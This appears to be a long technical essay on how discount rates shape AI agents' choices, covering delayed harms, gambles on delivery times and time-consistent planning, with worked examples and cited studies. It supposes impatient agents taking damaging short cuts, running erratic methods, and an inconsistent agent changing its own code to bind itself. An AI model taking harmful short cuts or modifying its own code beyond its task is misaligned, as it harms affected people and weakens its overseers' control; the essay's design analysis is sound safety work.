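The cost of fishing might still protect the fish. Suppose a fisherman's daily catch is a thousandth of the stock, a fish sells for 10 and a day's labour costs 100. Fishing stops paying once the stock falls to 10,000, so even an owner who cares nothing about the future leaves those fish alone. Sinn argues that this is realistic for fish scattered across an ocean, but less so for animals that gather in groups, such as the Peruvian anchovy, which may be easy to catch down to the last one. The protection also fails if the species can't survive at the level where fishing stops. If it needs 20,000 fish to sustain itself, the remaining 10,000 will die out.

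Diminishing benefits can also protect a resource. In *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser considered an owner whose benefit doesn't rise in proportion to the harvest. They found that extinction is optimal at high interest rates only if the initial stock is small. If the stock is large enough, extinction need not be optimal even at an infinite interest rate. An owner who cares only about today stops fishing when another fish would add nothing to today's benefit, and a large stock may be able to replace the fish already caught.

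A patient owner can also destroy a resource when the stock is small. Cropper proved that if a species needs a minimum population to survive, and catching the last few animals is still profitable, extinction is optimal whenever the stock starts close enough to that minimum. This holds even at a low discount rate, because the population would take too long to recover. Making an agent more patient therefore won't always save a resource that is nearly gone.

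Economists disagree about how often real owners face Clark's conditions. Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn (2007), in *Economics of overexploitation revisited*, found that in four fisheries, including one for the slow-growing orange roughy, the stock that maximises discounted profit is larger than the stock that gives the biggest sustainable catch. Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010), in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, replied that the fear of extinction under private ownership is not baseless. The other side answered in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources: Comment* that extinction "cannot be presumed" even when the discount rate is much larger than a very low growth rate.

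Both sides can be right, because the answer depends on how quickly costs rise as the fish stock shrinks. There is also little data on how impatient real fishers are. *Time discounting and the overexploitation of coral reefs* (Teh, Teh and colleagues, 2013) described reef fishers' discount rates as largely unknown when it set out to compare them with fish growth in 48 small fisheries.

Users who share a resource need outside enforcement, and impatience makes them harder to regulate. Copeland and Taylor (2009), in *Trade tragedy and the commons*, combine growth rates, death rates, time preference and technology into three measures that together determine whether a country can regulate a resource: its power to punish, its excess harvesting capacity, and the incentive to extinguish the resource. A group of steeply discounting agents would do badly on at least two of these, because later punishment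 hardly affects them and they gain little from leaving anything for later.

Steep discounting protects resources that take a long time to exploit. The agent that discounts at 35% an hour won't spend three weeks building a fishing boat. But it will use up things it can turn into reward within hours, such as stored fuel, a line of credit, customers' goodwill, or machinery that somebody else has maintained.

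### A choice between a safe path and a short cut

In a small example that combines risk and delayed harm, an agent earns one prize for finishing its only job. The safe path takes 24 hours and always works. The short cut takes one hour and works half the time, but either way it causes damage 72 hours after the start. The designer has made the agent's reward count this damage in full, as a loss of 20 prizes. With an hourly discount factor of $\gamma$, the safe path is worth $\gamma^{24}$ and the short cut is worth $0.5\gamma - 20\gamma^{72}$.

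| Discount factor per hour | Half-life | Safe path | Short cut: expected prize | Short cut: damage | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 hours | 0.79 | 0.50 | 9.7 | Safe path |
| 0.96 | 17 hours | 0.38 | 0.48 | 1.1 | Safe path |
| 0.90 | 6.6 hours | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.01 | Short cut |
| 0.65 | 1.6 hours | 0.00003 | 0.33 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | Short cut |

The agent switches to the short cut when its half-life drops below about 11 hours. Without the damage, it would switch at about 23 hours. Between those two figures, the agent takes the safe path only because its reward counts the damage. If the designer forgot to include the damage, an agent with a half-life of 17 hours would take the short cut.

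Over 100 jobs, an agent that takes the safe path earns 100 prizes and does no damage. One that takes the shortcut earns about 50 and does damage worth 2,000. The second agent is following the best policy for the discount factor its designer chose, so it isn't making a mistake.

Changing the timing can fix the problem without changing the discounting. The agent that discounts at 35% an hour would choose the safe path if it took less than about 2.6 hours. A fine of half a prize would also be enough if it were charged as soon as the short cut ends, but a fine charged only when the damage appears would have to be about 10¹³ prizes.

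Impatience makes an agent reckless only where the safe option is slower or the harm comes later. If the damage in the example came at the end of the first hour, the 35%-an-hour agent would count it as a loss of 13 prizes and refuse the short cut. At the same discount rate, a crash ten seconds away keeps 99.9% of its weight, so an agent that drives a car and is penalised for collisions has a strong reason to brake. A designer can therefore list an agent's possible actions and look for those whose harm takes several half-lives to appear, or whose safe alternative takes that long to complete.

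### What experiments have measured

A brief search found no reinforcement-learning experiment that varies the discount factor and counts delayed harms or safety violations, so the argument that steep discounting leads to recklessness relies on calculations like these.

The experiments of Thomas and colleagues come fairly close to testing whether steep discounting makes agents reckless, but they vary how far ahead the agent predicts rather than how steeply it discounts. They trained simulated robots to move forward and counted safety violations, which for most of the robots meant falling over. Their method, which predicts a few steps ahead and penalises unsafe outcomes, earned competitive rewards with fewer violations than several methods that don't predict. Predicting 10 steps ahead worked slightly better than predicting 5. The discount factor was 0.99 throughout, so a fall ten steps away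 kept about 90% of its weight.

A direct test would train agents with different discount factors on the same task, vary the delay before the same violation occurs, and count violations without discounting them. It would also have to distinguish a preference for the short cut from a failure to learn. With a discount factor of 0.65 and a safe path of 24 steps, the final reward is worth only 0.00003 of its full value at the first decision, which ordinary training noise could easily hide. An agent that took the short cut might therefore never have learned that the safe path leads to a reward. Researchers could check for this by computing the best policy exactly, as in the table above, and comparing it with the trained agent's behaviour. If the agent takes the short cut at a discount factor for which the safe path is better, impatience alone doesn't explain its choice.

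## Checking for gambling on delivery times

In the previous section's gambles, the agent accepted a chance of failure because the safe method was slower. A discounting agent will also gamble when the risky option is no faster on average. Given a choice between getting a prize after exactly five hours and getting the same prize at a random time that averages five hours, it picks the random time. This is the only case where an ordinary discounter seeks uncertainty for its own sake, and steeper discounting makes the preference much stronger.

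Economists call this kind of gamble a time lottery. The prize is fixed and only its date is uncertain. *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (2021) considers a payment that arrives at an early date $t_1$ with probability $p$ and otherwise at a later date $t_2$, and compares it with a certain payment at the average date, $pt_1 + (1-p)t_2$. *Risk and Intertemporal Preferences over Time Lotteries* (2022) calls a preference risk-seeking if the lottery is always at least as good as the certain payment, and risk-averse if the certain payment is always at least as good.

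Suppose the lottery is an even chance of waiting one hour or nine. For the 35%-an-hour agent, a prize of one unit is then worth

$$\tfrac12 \times 0.65 + \tfrac12 \times 0.65^9 = 0.335$$

now, while the same prize after a certain five hours is worth $0.65^5$, or 0.116. The lottery is worth 2.9 times as much. Moving the prize from hour five to hour one adds 0.534 to its value, but moving it from hour five to hour nine takes away only 0.095, because by hour five there is little value left to lose.

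Preferring the lottery is less strange in an agent that discounts because it might be shut down. If a patient agent has a 35% chance of being shut down each hour, it would be foolish to choose the certain delivery at hour five, because it has only an 11.6% chance of still running then, compared with 33.5% at the lottery's delivery time.

### The proof from convexity

The result depends only on the discount function being convex, which means that the curve falls steeply at first and then flattens out. A convex curve never dips below any of its tangent lines. If $\mu$ is the average delivery time, the tangent at $\mu$ gives

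$$f(t) \ge f(\mu) + f'(\mu)\,(t-\mu)$$

for every possible time $t$. Now average both sides over the random delivery time $T$. The average of $T-\mu$ is zero, so the last term disappears and

$$E[f(T)] \ge f(\mu)$$

This is Jensen's inequality. The left side is the average weight the agent gives to the prize in the lottery, and the right side is the weight at the certain date.

Exponential and hyperbolic discounting both meet the condition. The second derivative of the exponential curve $e^{-\delta t}$ is $\delta^2 e^{-\delta t}$, and that of the standard hyperbolic curve $1/(1+kt)$ is $2k^2/(1+kt)^3$. Both derivatives are positive at every delay, so both curves are strictly convex and the agent strictly prefers the lottery.

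DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020) prove in *Supplement to "Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience"* that no curve can make an agent always prefer a guaranteed delivery date to a gamble on the date if time is unlimited and the weight keeps falling but stays positive. Such a curve would have to be concave, falling at least as fast in each step as in the one before, so it would eventually drop below zero. They also show that an agent can prefer only a finite number of guaranteed dates to an even chance of delivery one step earlier or one step later.

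The first proof doesn't apply to the hard cut-off from the section on takeovers, because the cut-off's weight doesn't keep falling. Suppose rewards count in full for ten hours and then for nothing. The agent prefers certain delivery at eight hours to an even chance of four or twelve, since the lottery might miss the deadline. But it prefers an even chance of eight or sixteen to certain delivery at twelve, since twelve hours is too late. An agent with a cut-off is therefore careful while it is on schedule and gambles once it has fallen behind.

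### How steepness magnifies the preference

For an exponential discounter with half-life $H$, an even chance of delivery $s$ hours before or after the average date is worth

$$\tfrac12\left(2^{s/H} + 2^{-s/H}\right)$$

times as much as delivery on the average date. Only the spread measured in half-lives matters. A spread of a tenth of a half-life either way adds about 0.2% to the value, a spread of one half-life adds 25%, and a spread of ten multiplies it by 512.

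The table applies this to the choice between guaranteed delivery in five hours and an even chance of delivery in one hour or nine. The last column gives the guaranteed delay that the agent considers exactly as good as the lottery.

| Discount factor per hour | Half-life | Value of the lottery relative to a certain five hours | Certain delay of equal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 hours | 1.0008 | 4 h 55 min |
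| 0.90 | 6.6 hours | 1.09 | 4 h 11 min |
| 0.65 | 1.6 hours | 2.9 | 2 h 32 min |
| 0.30 | 35 minutes | 62 | 1 h 35 min |

With even steeper discounting, the last column approaches one hour, the fastest time the lottery allows. Koenig and Liu (2002) describe the same effect in AI planning in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, where they interpret discounting as a model of agents that are "optimistic in the face of uncertainty". If an agent earns one unit on reaching its goal and nothing before, its discounted reward is $\gamma^T$, where $T$ is the time taken. This is also an exponential utility function with $T$ as the cost. Koenig, Muise and Sanner, in *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs*, describe the extreme risk-seeking case of such functions as "hoping for the best case".

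Hyperbolic discounting weakens the preference for gambling on delivery times when delays are long. A hyperbolic agent with the same half-life of 1.6 hours values an even chance of delivery in one or nine hours 1.6 times as much as certain delivery in five hours. But it values an even chance of 96 or 104 hours only 0.16% more than a certain 100 hours, because the hyperbolic curve is almost flat by then. The agent that discounts by 35% an hour still values that lottery 2.9 times as much as the certain delivery.

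### What people choose

People don't generally behave like this. In *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience*, DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020) asked subjects to choose between certain and random payment dates, and paid them according to their choices. One treatment used short delays and the other used long ones. Contrary to the prediction, almost none of the subjects always favoured the random date.

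*Monotone additive statistics* (2021) reports that, over five such choices, 2.9% of subjects were risk-seeking every time, 12.4% were risk-averse every time, and 84.7% were sometimes one and sometimes the other. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would have a 3.1% chance of being risk-seeking all five times, so chance alone would produce about as many consistently risk-seeking subjects as the experiment found. The consistently risk-averse group is four times as large as chance would predict. The mixed majority is harder to interpret, since it may include both people who answered carelessly and people whose attitude really depends on the dates. The paper also cites a separate experiment by Ebert that found both risk-seeking and risk-averse subjects.

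The preference for random delivery dates therefore comes from the arithmetic of the standard discounting model, not from copying people. An agent that maximises expected discounted reward has it even if nobody who built the agent shares it or has noticed it.

### Why caution about amounts doesn't help

An obvious remedy is to make the agent risk-averse, usually by giving it a utility function $u$ that rises more slowly as the prize gets bigger. If utility is the square root of the number of paperclips, for example, the agent would rather have 26 paperclips for certain than an even chance of 100 or none.

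This has no effect on its choice between dates. In the supplement, DeJarnette and colleagues write the lottery's advantage over the certain date as

$$\bigl(E[f(T)] - f(\mu)\bigr)\,\bigl(u(c+x)-u(c)\bigr)$$

where $x$ is the prize and $c$ is what the agent receives anyway. The second bracket is positive for any agent that wants the prize, whatever the curvature of $u$, so the first bracket alone decides the choice. With 100 paperclips as the prize and a square-root utility, the 35%-an-hour agent compares $10 \times 0.335$ with $10 \times 0.116$, and the lottery is still worth 2.9 times as much. Training an AI to be cautious about gaining or losing resources, a separate safety proposal, would leave this kind of gambling untouched.

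### The repair

The caution has to apply after discounting. For each possible outcome, the agent can calculate the discounted value $v = \gamma^T u(x)$, transform it with a further function $\varphi$, and only then take the average. If $\varphi$ is the logarithm, the agent averages

$$\ln v = T\ln\gamma + \ln u(x)$$

which is a straight line in $T$. Only the average date then matters, so the agent is indifferent between the lottery and the certain date. If $\varphi$ is more concave than the logarithm, the agent prefers the certain date. With $\varphi(v) = -1/v$, the 35%-an-hour agent treats the even chance of one or nine hours like a certain delay of 7 hours 28 minutes, where before it was 2 hours 32 minutes. A hyperbolic discounter needs a stronger transformation, because $-\ln(1+kt)$ is still convex. For that agent $-1/v$ only produces indifference.

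The repair has a price. Suppose the agent can choose between two lotteries:

- an even chance of 20 paperclips in one hour or 10 paperclips in nine hours
- an even chance of 10 paperclips in one hour or 20 paperclips in nine hours

The first lottery puts the bigger prize on the earlier date, and DeJarnette and colleagues call a preference for it stochastic impatience. An ordinary discounter is always stochastically impatient. The 35%-an-hour agent, for example, values the first lottery at 6.6 paperclips and the second at 3.5. With a logarithmic $\varphi$ the two lotteries tie, because the logarithm adds up the prizes and delays, which are the same in both. With anything more concave, the agent prefers the second lottery. The repaired agent begins to violate stochastic impatience at exactly the point where it stops gambling on dates. DeJarnette and colleagues prove more generally that, in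 a very broad class of models, an agent that even once chooses a guaranteed date over a lottery with the same average date must violate stochastic impatience somewhere.

It isn't obvious that a designer should mind if an agent picks the second lottery. The agent is in effect buying insurance, since a bigger prize partly makes up for a long wait. In *Stochastic impatience and the separation of time and risk preferences*, Dillenberger, Gottlieb and Ortoleva (2025) find that economists have for years used models that imply the same kind of choice, apparently without noticing. These models have separate settings for a person's dislike of risk and their willingness to shift consumption between dates. Stochastic impatience holds only if the two settings are close enough together, and every application they know of the most widely used model violates it. Under the settings published in several well-known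 papers, a person would prefer an even chance of a permanent 10% rise in consumption today or a 20% rise next year to an even chance of a 20% rise today or a 10% rise next year.

Designers can also use the result to test an agent with one question. An agent that chooses the bigger prize on the later date must have some caution beyond ordinary discounting. The opposite answer is less informative, because a mildly cautious agent may show its caution only when the prizes are larger or closer together in size.

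A more serious problem for an AI agent is the chance that a task never finishes. Any $\varphi$ that is more concave than the logarithm all the way down to zero goes to minus infinity at zero. The repaired agent would therefore assign a value of minus infinity to any plan that might never deliver the prize. Almost every real plan carries that risk, so the agent could not choose between them.

A milder transformation avoids this but repairs only part of the problem. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, developed a reinforcement-learning method that lets engineers choose the discount function and the attitude to risk separately. One of their options is entropic risk, which scores a random discounted total $G$ as

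$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln E\bigl[e^{-\beta G}\bigr]$$

with a larger $\beta$ meaning more caution. In their example, an agent on a grid picks one of six targets, each with a fixed arrival time and most with uncertain payoffs. With a discount factor of 0.8 per step, an agent with no aversion to risk goes for an even chance of 70 or nothing. At $\beta = 1.5$ it goes for a guaranteed 20 that takes longer to reach.

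The same measure gives inconsistent protection against gambling on delivery times. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a prize of 100 paperclips, the agent that discounts by 35% an hour scores an even chance of delivery in one or nine hours at 3.5 and certain delivery in five hours at 11.6, so it chooses certain delivery. With a prize of one paperclip, the scores are 0.31 and 0.12, so it gambles. Under this measure, the agent prefers a certain delivery time only while the discounted prize stays above $1/\beta$, which is two paperclips here. Steep discounting shrinks prizes to that level quickly. A prize of 100 paperclips reaches it after about nine hours for this agent and after about 16 days for an agent that discounts by 1% an hour.

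DeJarnette and colleagues offer another fix that keeps stochastic impatience. It keeps the independence axiom for gambles within one period but relaxes it across periods. The axiom holds that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble shouldn't change which of them is better. Relaxing it may be a serious drawback in a machine, because step-by-step planning methods often rely on a similar property. Moghimi and colleagues, for example, need such a property to prove that their method finds the best plan.

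### Erratic and steady methods

An agent that prefers random delivery dates would also prefer erratic methods to steady ones in its work. Suppose it has to process a batch of data. One script always takes three hours. Another takes one hour if some saved results are still usable and nine hours if they aren't, with an even chance of each. The erratic script averages five hours, but an agent that discounts by 35% an hour values it at 0.335 and the steady one at 0.275, so it runs the erratic script. Over 100 batches it needs about 500 hours of work, compared with 300 for the steady script. An agent that discounts by 1% an hour picks the steady script.

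The length of the slow case barely affects a steep discounter's choice. If the erratic script took 9,000 hours, about a year, when the saved results were unusable, its value would fall only from 0.335 to 0.325, and the agent would still run it. Anyone who had planned the next day's work around the batch would have an even chance of not having it in time. Average completion time can therefore be a poor guide to what a steep discounter will choose, so reviewers should also look at the spread of completion times.

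With penalties, the agent prefers a fixed date to a random one with the same average, because it multiplies fines by the same convex weights. For the agent that discounts at 35% an hour, a fine that is equally likely to arrive after one hour or nine counts 2.9 times as much as one that arrives after exactly five. A supervisor can therefore deter the agent more strongly by inspecting at unpredictable times, without raising the fine or inspecting more often.

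The supervisor can also reduce the gambling by spreading out the reward. If the agent earns its unit of reward in equal hourly instalments as the batch progresses, a slow run still earns some reward in the first few hours. For the agent that discounts by 35% an hour, the steady three-hour script is then worth 0.449 and the erratic one 0.426, so it switches to the steady script. It still prefers the erratic script to a steady one that takes five hours, but values it 1.3 times as much, down from 2.9 times.

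## Choosing a discount curve that keeps plans consistent

The 35%-an-hour agent sticks to its plans unless it learns something new. If it decides now to start a job in ten hours, it will still want to start the job when the time comes. Economists call such an agent time-consistent. Most discount curves produce agents that plan one thing and then do another, so a supervisor who checks their plans can't rely on them to follow those plans.

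### How a plan reverses

*Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas* gives an example of a curve that weights a reward at 1 if it comes now, 0.1 if it is one step away and 0.09 if it is two steps away. Suppose the agent can have either 1 unit at step one or 5 units at step two. At first it values these options at 0.1 and 0.45, so it plans to wait for the 5 units. At step one, the single unit is available immediately and is worth 1, while the 5 units are one step away and are worth 0.5. The agent therefore takes the single unit, although neither the rewards nor its information has changed.

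The reversal happens because the agent discounts the same wait by different amounts at different times. Before step one, waiting from step one to step two reduces a reward's weight by 10%. At step one, the same wait reduces it by 90%. The agent therefore reverses its plan whenever the later reward is between 1.11 and 10 times the earlier one. Exponential discounting reduces the weight by the same percentage for each step of delay, so it doesn't cause these reversals. A designer can test a curve by dividing each weight by the one before it. If the results differ, some pair of rewards will cause a reversal.

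*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) mentions that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. The hyperbolic curve $1/(1+kt)$ produces this reversal whenever $k$ is above 0.1 per day.

Rasmusen points out that most models that people call hyperbolic don't contain a hyperbola. They use a simpler substitute, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which gives a weight of 1 to immediate rewards and $\beta\delta^t$ to rewards $t$ steps away. The weights 1, 0.1 and 0.09 fit this formula with $\beta = 1/9$ and $\delta = 0.9$. A true hyperbola through the first two weights would have a third weight of 0.053, and the agent would still reverse its choice.

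### The condition for consistency

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that if a reward's weight depends only on how far away it is, a person who keeps reconsidering a plan will stick to it only if they discount all future dates at a constant rate. Someone deciding in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958 will then make the same decision in 1957, because the relative importance of the two years hasn't changed. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, restate the result for artificial agents. Only exponential curves, which discount at a constant rate, keep plans consistent, and they do so at any discount factor.

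Weights can also depend on the calendar. Strotz's example is a glass of champagne on 26 September, which he may value because the date is near or because it is his birthday. The first kind of weight changes as the date approaches, and the second doesn't. Lattimore and Hutter cover both kinds by giving the agent a separate list of weights for each time at which it makes a choice. If $d^k_t$ is the weight that the agent at time $k$ gives to a reward at date $t$, their theorem is that its plans are consistent in every environment exactly when

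$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \qquad \text{for all } t \ge k$$

for some positive number $\alpha_k$ at each time $k$. In other words, the weights at each later time must be a rescaling of the original weights.

One half of the proof is that multiplying every weight by the same number multiplies the value of every plan by that number, so the best plan stays the best. For the other half, suppose the ratio between two dates' weights changes over time. One can then choose a reward for each date so that the agent first prefers one and later the other, as with the 1 unit and the 5 units above. Strotz's result is the special case in which the same curve moves forward with the agent. Consistency then requires each weight to be a fixed multiple of the one before, which is exponential discounting.

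Even a hyperbolic discount curve keeps plans consistent if the designer fixes it to calendar dates. Rasmusen imagines planning for his eight-year-old daughter with a discount rate of 10% a year until 2015 and 5% a year after that. Those plans are consistent because the rate for each year never changes. They would become inconsistent if, every year, he used 10% for the next seven years and 5% after that. An agent with calendar-based weights needs a clock that keeps running when someone restarts the agent, since resetting the clock would move the whole curve forward.

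One of the remedies for delayed harm fails the same test. Suppose a designer gives rewards a discount factor of 0.65 an hour and harms a factor of 0.99, and has the agent subtract total harm from total reward. The agent considers an action ten hours from now that would bring 1 unit of reward and 0.1 units of harm together. From ten hours away the reward counts as 0.013 and the harm as 0.09, so the agent plans to refrain. When the time comes, they count as 1 and 0.1, and the agent goes ahead. The combined value is inconsistent over time even though each curve is exponential. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (Ekeland and Lazrak, 2008) finds a similar problem for a government that adds up the welfare of successive generations, because the government's overall discount curve is a mixture of two exponentials. An agent that first minimises harm and uses reward only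 to break ties avoids the conflict, because each ranking stays the same over time and the agent never trades one against the other.

### End dates and moving windows

Whether a hard cut-off keeps plans consistent depends on how the designer defines it. If rewards count in full until midnight on Friday, an agent on Wednesday gives the remaining hours the same weights as it did on Monday, so the rescaling number is 1 and the agent keeps its plan. If rewards always count in full for the next $H$ steps, the window moves forward with the agent. A reward just beyond the window has a weight of 0 now and 1 a step later. No rescaling can turn 0 into 1, so the plan can change.

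Lattimore and Hutter give an extreme example of inconsistent planning. At each step, their agent can either collect a single reward or wait. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on, and waiting gives no reward. The agent has a two-step window, so it counts only rewards at the current step and the next one. At the first step it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and waits. At the second step it compares 2/3 with 3/4, and waits again. Because the next reward is always larger, the agent keeps planning to collect at the next step and never does.

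An exponential discounter always stops eventually in this environment. With a discount factor of 0.65 per step, it takes the reward of 1/2 immediately, because 2/3 one step later is worth only 0.43 to it. With a factor of 0.99, it waits eight steps for 9/10 or nine steps for 10/11, which it values equally. Even the agent with the 0.65 factor earns more than the agent with the moving window, which doesn't discount the next step at all.

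Programs that play games by searching a fixed number of moves ahead also use a moving window. Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble because most strategic games don't reward players in this way. An agent that works for a business could encounter such rewards more often, for example if a report improves slightly with each extra day of research.

A fixed end date requires the designer to know in advance how long the agent should work. Shortly before the end, the agent also has no reason to preserve anything that would be useful afterwards. Renewing the date doesn't solve this. If the agent gets a new deadline every midnight, Tuesday's rewards count for nothing until Monday is over and then count in full. On Monday evening, the agent would therefore give up all of Tuesday's output for one more unit before midnight. A single end date for the whole project avoids these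 daily reversals.

### Curves that are nearly consistent

No real program calculates its weights perfectly, so it matters whether small errors can cause endless postponement. Lattimore and Hutter proved that they can't. They measure the agent's regret, which is the value of its best original plan minus the value of what it actually does, both calculated with the original weights. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, then

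$$\text{regret} \le \epsilon + D_{1,t} + \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} D_{k,k+1}$$

Here $D_{k,j}$ is the difference between the weights used at times $k$ and $j$, summed over the dates still ahead at both times. $\epsilon$ can be as small as one likes, and $t$ is the first time at which the rest of the original plan is worth at most $\epsilon$.

If the differences are all 0.001 and $t$ is 100, the agent loses at most about 0.1 units. But the errors add up, so a tiny difference at each step is less reassuring for an agent that reconsiders its plan a million times. A second theorem shows that some environments cause almost as much regret as the bound allows. For the agent with the two-step window, the weights change by a whole unit at every step, so the bound doesn't usefully limit its loss, and the agent loses the entire 2/3 it first planned to collect.

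Steep exponential discounting limits the regret from planning over a short window. Suppose the agent that discounts by 35% an hour plans only 24 hours ahead to save computing time. Its plans aren't perfectly consistent because the window moves, but everything beyond the window is worth only about 0.00009 units. By the theorem, its regret is less than 0.0002 units. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 an hour and the same window ignores up to 79 units, so the theorem's bound on its regret is too loose to be useful.

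### Naive, sophisticated and precommitted agents

If an agent's discount curve is inconsistent, its behaviour also depends on whether it foresees its own changes of mind and whether it can prevent them. Skalse and Abate show this with an agent that can buy a gym membership. Buying gives a reward of $-1$, exercising at the next step gives $-16$, and the benefit at the step after that is $30$. The agent can instead go home at either of the first two steps, for a reward of $0$. It weights a reward $t$ steps away by $1/(1+t)$.

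At the start, buying the membership and then exercising is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$, so it looks better than going home. After the agent buys it, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so going home looks better.

| Agent | How it plans | What it does | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | Makes one plan at the start and keeps to it | Buys and exercises | 1 |
| Naive | Makes a new plan at each step and assumes it will follow it | Buys and goes home | −1 |
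| Sophisticated | Predicts its later choices and plans around them | Goes home without buying | 0 |

Skalse and Abate call the precommitted agent "resolute". They prove that the three types behave identically under exponential discounting. With a discount factor of 0.65 per step, for example, the whole plan is worth about 1.3 at the start, and exercising is worth 3.5 after the purchase, so all three agents buy the membership and use it.

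A designer who puts a hyperbolic curve into an ordinary planning program will probably get a naive agent, because such programs make a new plan at each step and measure every delay from the present. Precommitment requires something that holds the agent to its first plan, and an inconsistent agent may try to create this by changing its own code. Strotz noted that people also pay to hold themselves to a plan. He took his own salary in twelve monthly instalments instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest he could have used.

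Naive planning can leave an agent much worse off. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (Huang and Nguyen-Huu, 2015) describes a smoker whose cost of quitting grows by about 65% with each unit of time. A smoker who never quits incurs the accumulated cost at death. With discount weights of $1/(1+t)$, the best plan at every moment is to quit one unit of time later, so the naive smoker never quits. Over a lifetime of ten units, the final cost is 148 times the cost of quitting at the start.

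In the same work, a naive agent becomes sophisticated by repeatedly revising its policy. In each round, it works out the best action at each moment, assuming its later selves will follow the current policy, and updates the policy to match. The smoker realises that its later selves will never quit, so it must choose between a penalty of 1 now and a penalty of 148 after ten units of time. Discounting reduces the later penalty to about 13, which is still more than 1, so the smoker quits at once. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) shows that a similar procedure takes at most $T-1$ rounds in a problem with $T$ periods, because each round corrects at least one more step.

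Sophistication would also help the agent with the two-step window. If it expects to wait at the third step, then at the second step it has to take the 2/3 or get nothing within its window, so at the first step it can safely wait for the 2/3. But Lattimore and Hutter found an equally stable pattern in which the agent collects at odd-numbered steps and so takes 1/2 immediately. The first self can choose the better pattern here, but its later selves must expect the same one. Ekeland and Lazrak found a continuous range of possible long-run outcomes in their model, because successive governments can't coordinate their expectations. Knowing a sophisticated agent's rewards and discount curve may therefore not be enough to predict what it will do. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as another reason to use consistent weights.

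A designer might also end up with an inconsistent curve by copying people, since many behavioural studies find that hyperbolic curves fit human choices better than exponential ones. Switching to an exponential curve afterwards isn't straightforward. Skalse and Abate studied programs that infer what someone wants from their behaviour. They found that even with unlimited data, many reward functions fit a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour equally well, and these can call for different actions under exponential discounting. This problem arises in nearly all environments unless the two curves discount the first step equally.

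### Experiments with different curves

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested three kinds of discount curve in a small simulation. At each step the agent could take 4 units immediately, which sent it back to the start, or move towards a reward of 1,000 units, which required six such moves in a row. Over 200 steps, always taking the small reward earned 792 units and always going for the large one earned 33,000.

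The agent already knew how the environment worked and chose its actions by Monte-Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of plans by simulating many possible futures. In most tests, it looked ten steps ahead and used 10,000 simulations. The researchers recorded its plan at every step and counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from the one planned at the previous step.

| Curve | Setting | Behaviour | Inconsistent actions |
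|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Factor of 0.4 or less | Always takes the small reward | 0 |
| Exponential | Factor of 0.5 | Switches erratically | 0 |
| Exponential | Factor of 0.6 or more | Always goes for the large reward | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | $k = 1.8$ | Always plans to start on the large reward at the next step | 200 |
| Hyperbolic | Other values from 1 to 3 | Always takes the small reward, or always goes for the large one | 0 |
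| Power | $t^{-1.01}$, where $t$ is the date | Takes the small reward for about 100 steps, then gradually changes over | 0 |

At $k = 1.8$ the agent always planned to take 4 units now and then make the six moves, but it never made the first move. Lamont and colleagues described it as "eternally procrastinating".

The agent with the power curve also changed its behaviour, but without breaking its plans. Its weights are attached to fixed dates, so they pass the rescaling test. The agent becomes more patient as it ages because its half-life grows, reaching about 99 steps at an age of 100 steps. The curve is therefore a poor choice for a designer who wants an agent to stay impatient.

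The settings in the table are a poor guide for designers because they don't follow from the paper's formulas. In the hyperbolic formula, a larger $k$ means steeper discounting, yet the agents with $k$ above 1.8 were far-sighted. By exact calculation, a hyperbolic agent that looks ten steps ahead should go straight for the 1,000 units at every value tested, and should start to procrastinate only when $k$ is above about 8. The exponential agent should switch at a factor of about 0.36, and the power agent should go for the large reward from the beginning. The approximate search may explain part of the difference, or the program may have used different formulas. The experiments still show that a planning program can procrastinate for ever, as the theory predicts.

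### Steep curves can be consistent

Hyperbolic discounting is different from extreme impatience, and steepness alone never causes an agent to reverse its plans. Even an exponential discounter that values a reward one hour away at a millionth of its full value will not reverse a plan because of its discounting.

Inconsistency doesn't require impatience. Rasmusen describes someone who always cares little about the present year and a lot about later ones. In 2010 this person plans to spend heavily in 2015, but when 2015 comes, they put the spending off again. Strotz also noted that an inconsistent spendthrift may be more careful with money than a consistent planner who discounts more steeply.

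The table compares exponential and hyperbolic curves with the same half-lives. The middle columns show how large a reward the agent would need to wait an extra hour instead of taking 1 unit, first when the unit is available now and then when it is 100 hours away.

| Curve | Half-life | Needed to wait, unit available now | Needed to wait, unit 100 hours away | Weight of a reward a week away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
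| Exponential, 0.65 an hour | 1.6 hours | 1.54 | 1.54 | 4 × 10⁻³² |
| Hyperbolic | 1.6 hours | 1.62 | 1.01 | 0.0095 |
| Exponential, 0.99 an hour | 69 hours | 1.010 | 1.010 | 0.18 |
| Hyperbolic | 69 hours | 1.014 | 1.006 | 0.29 |

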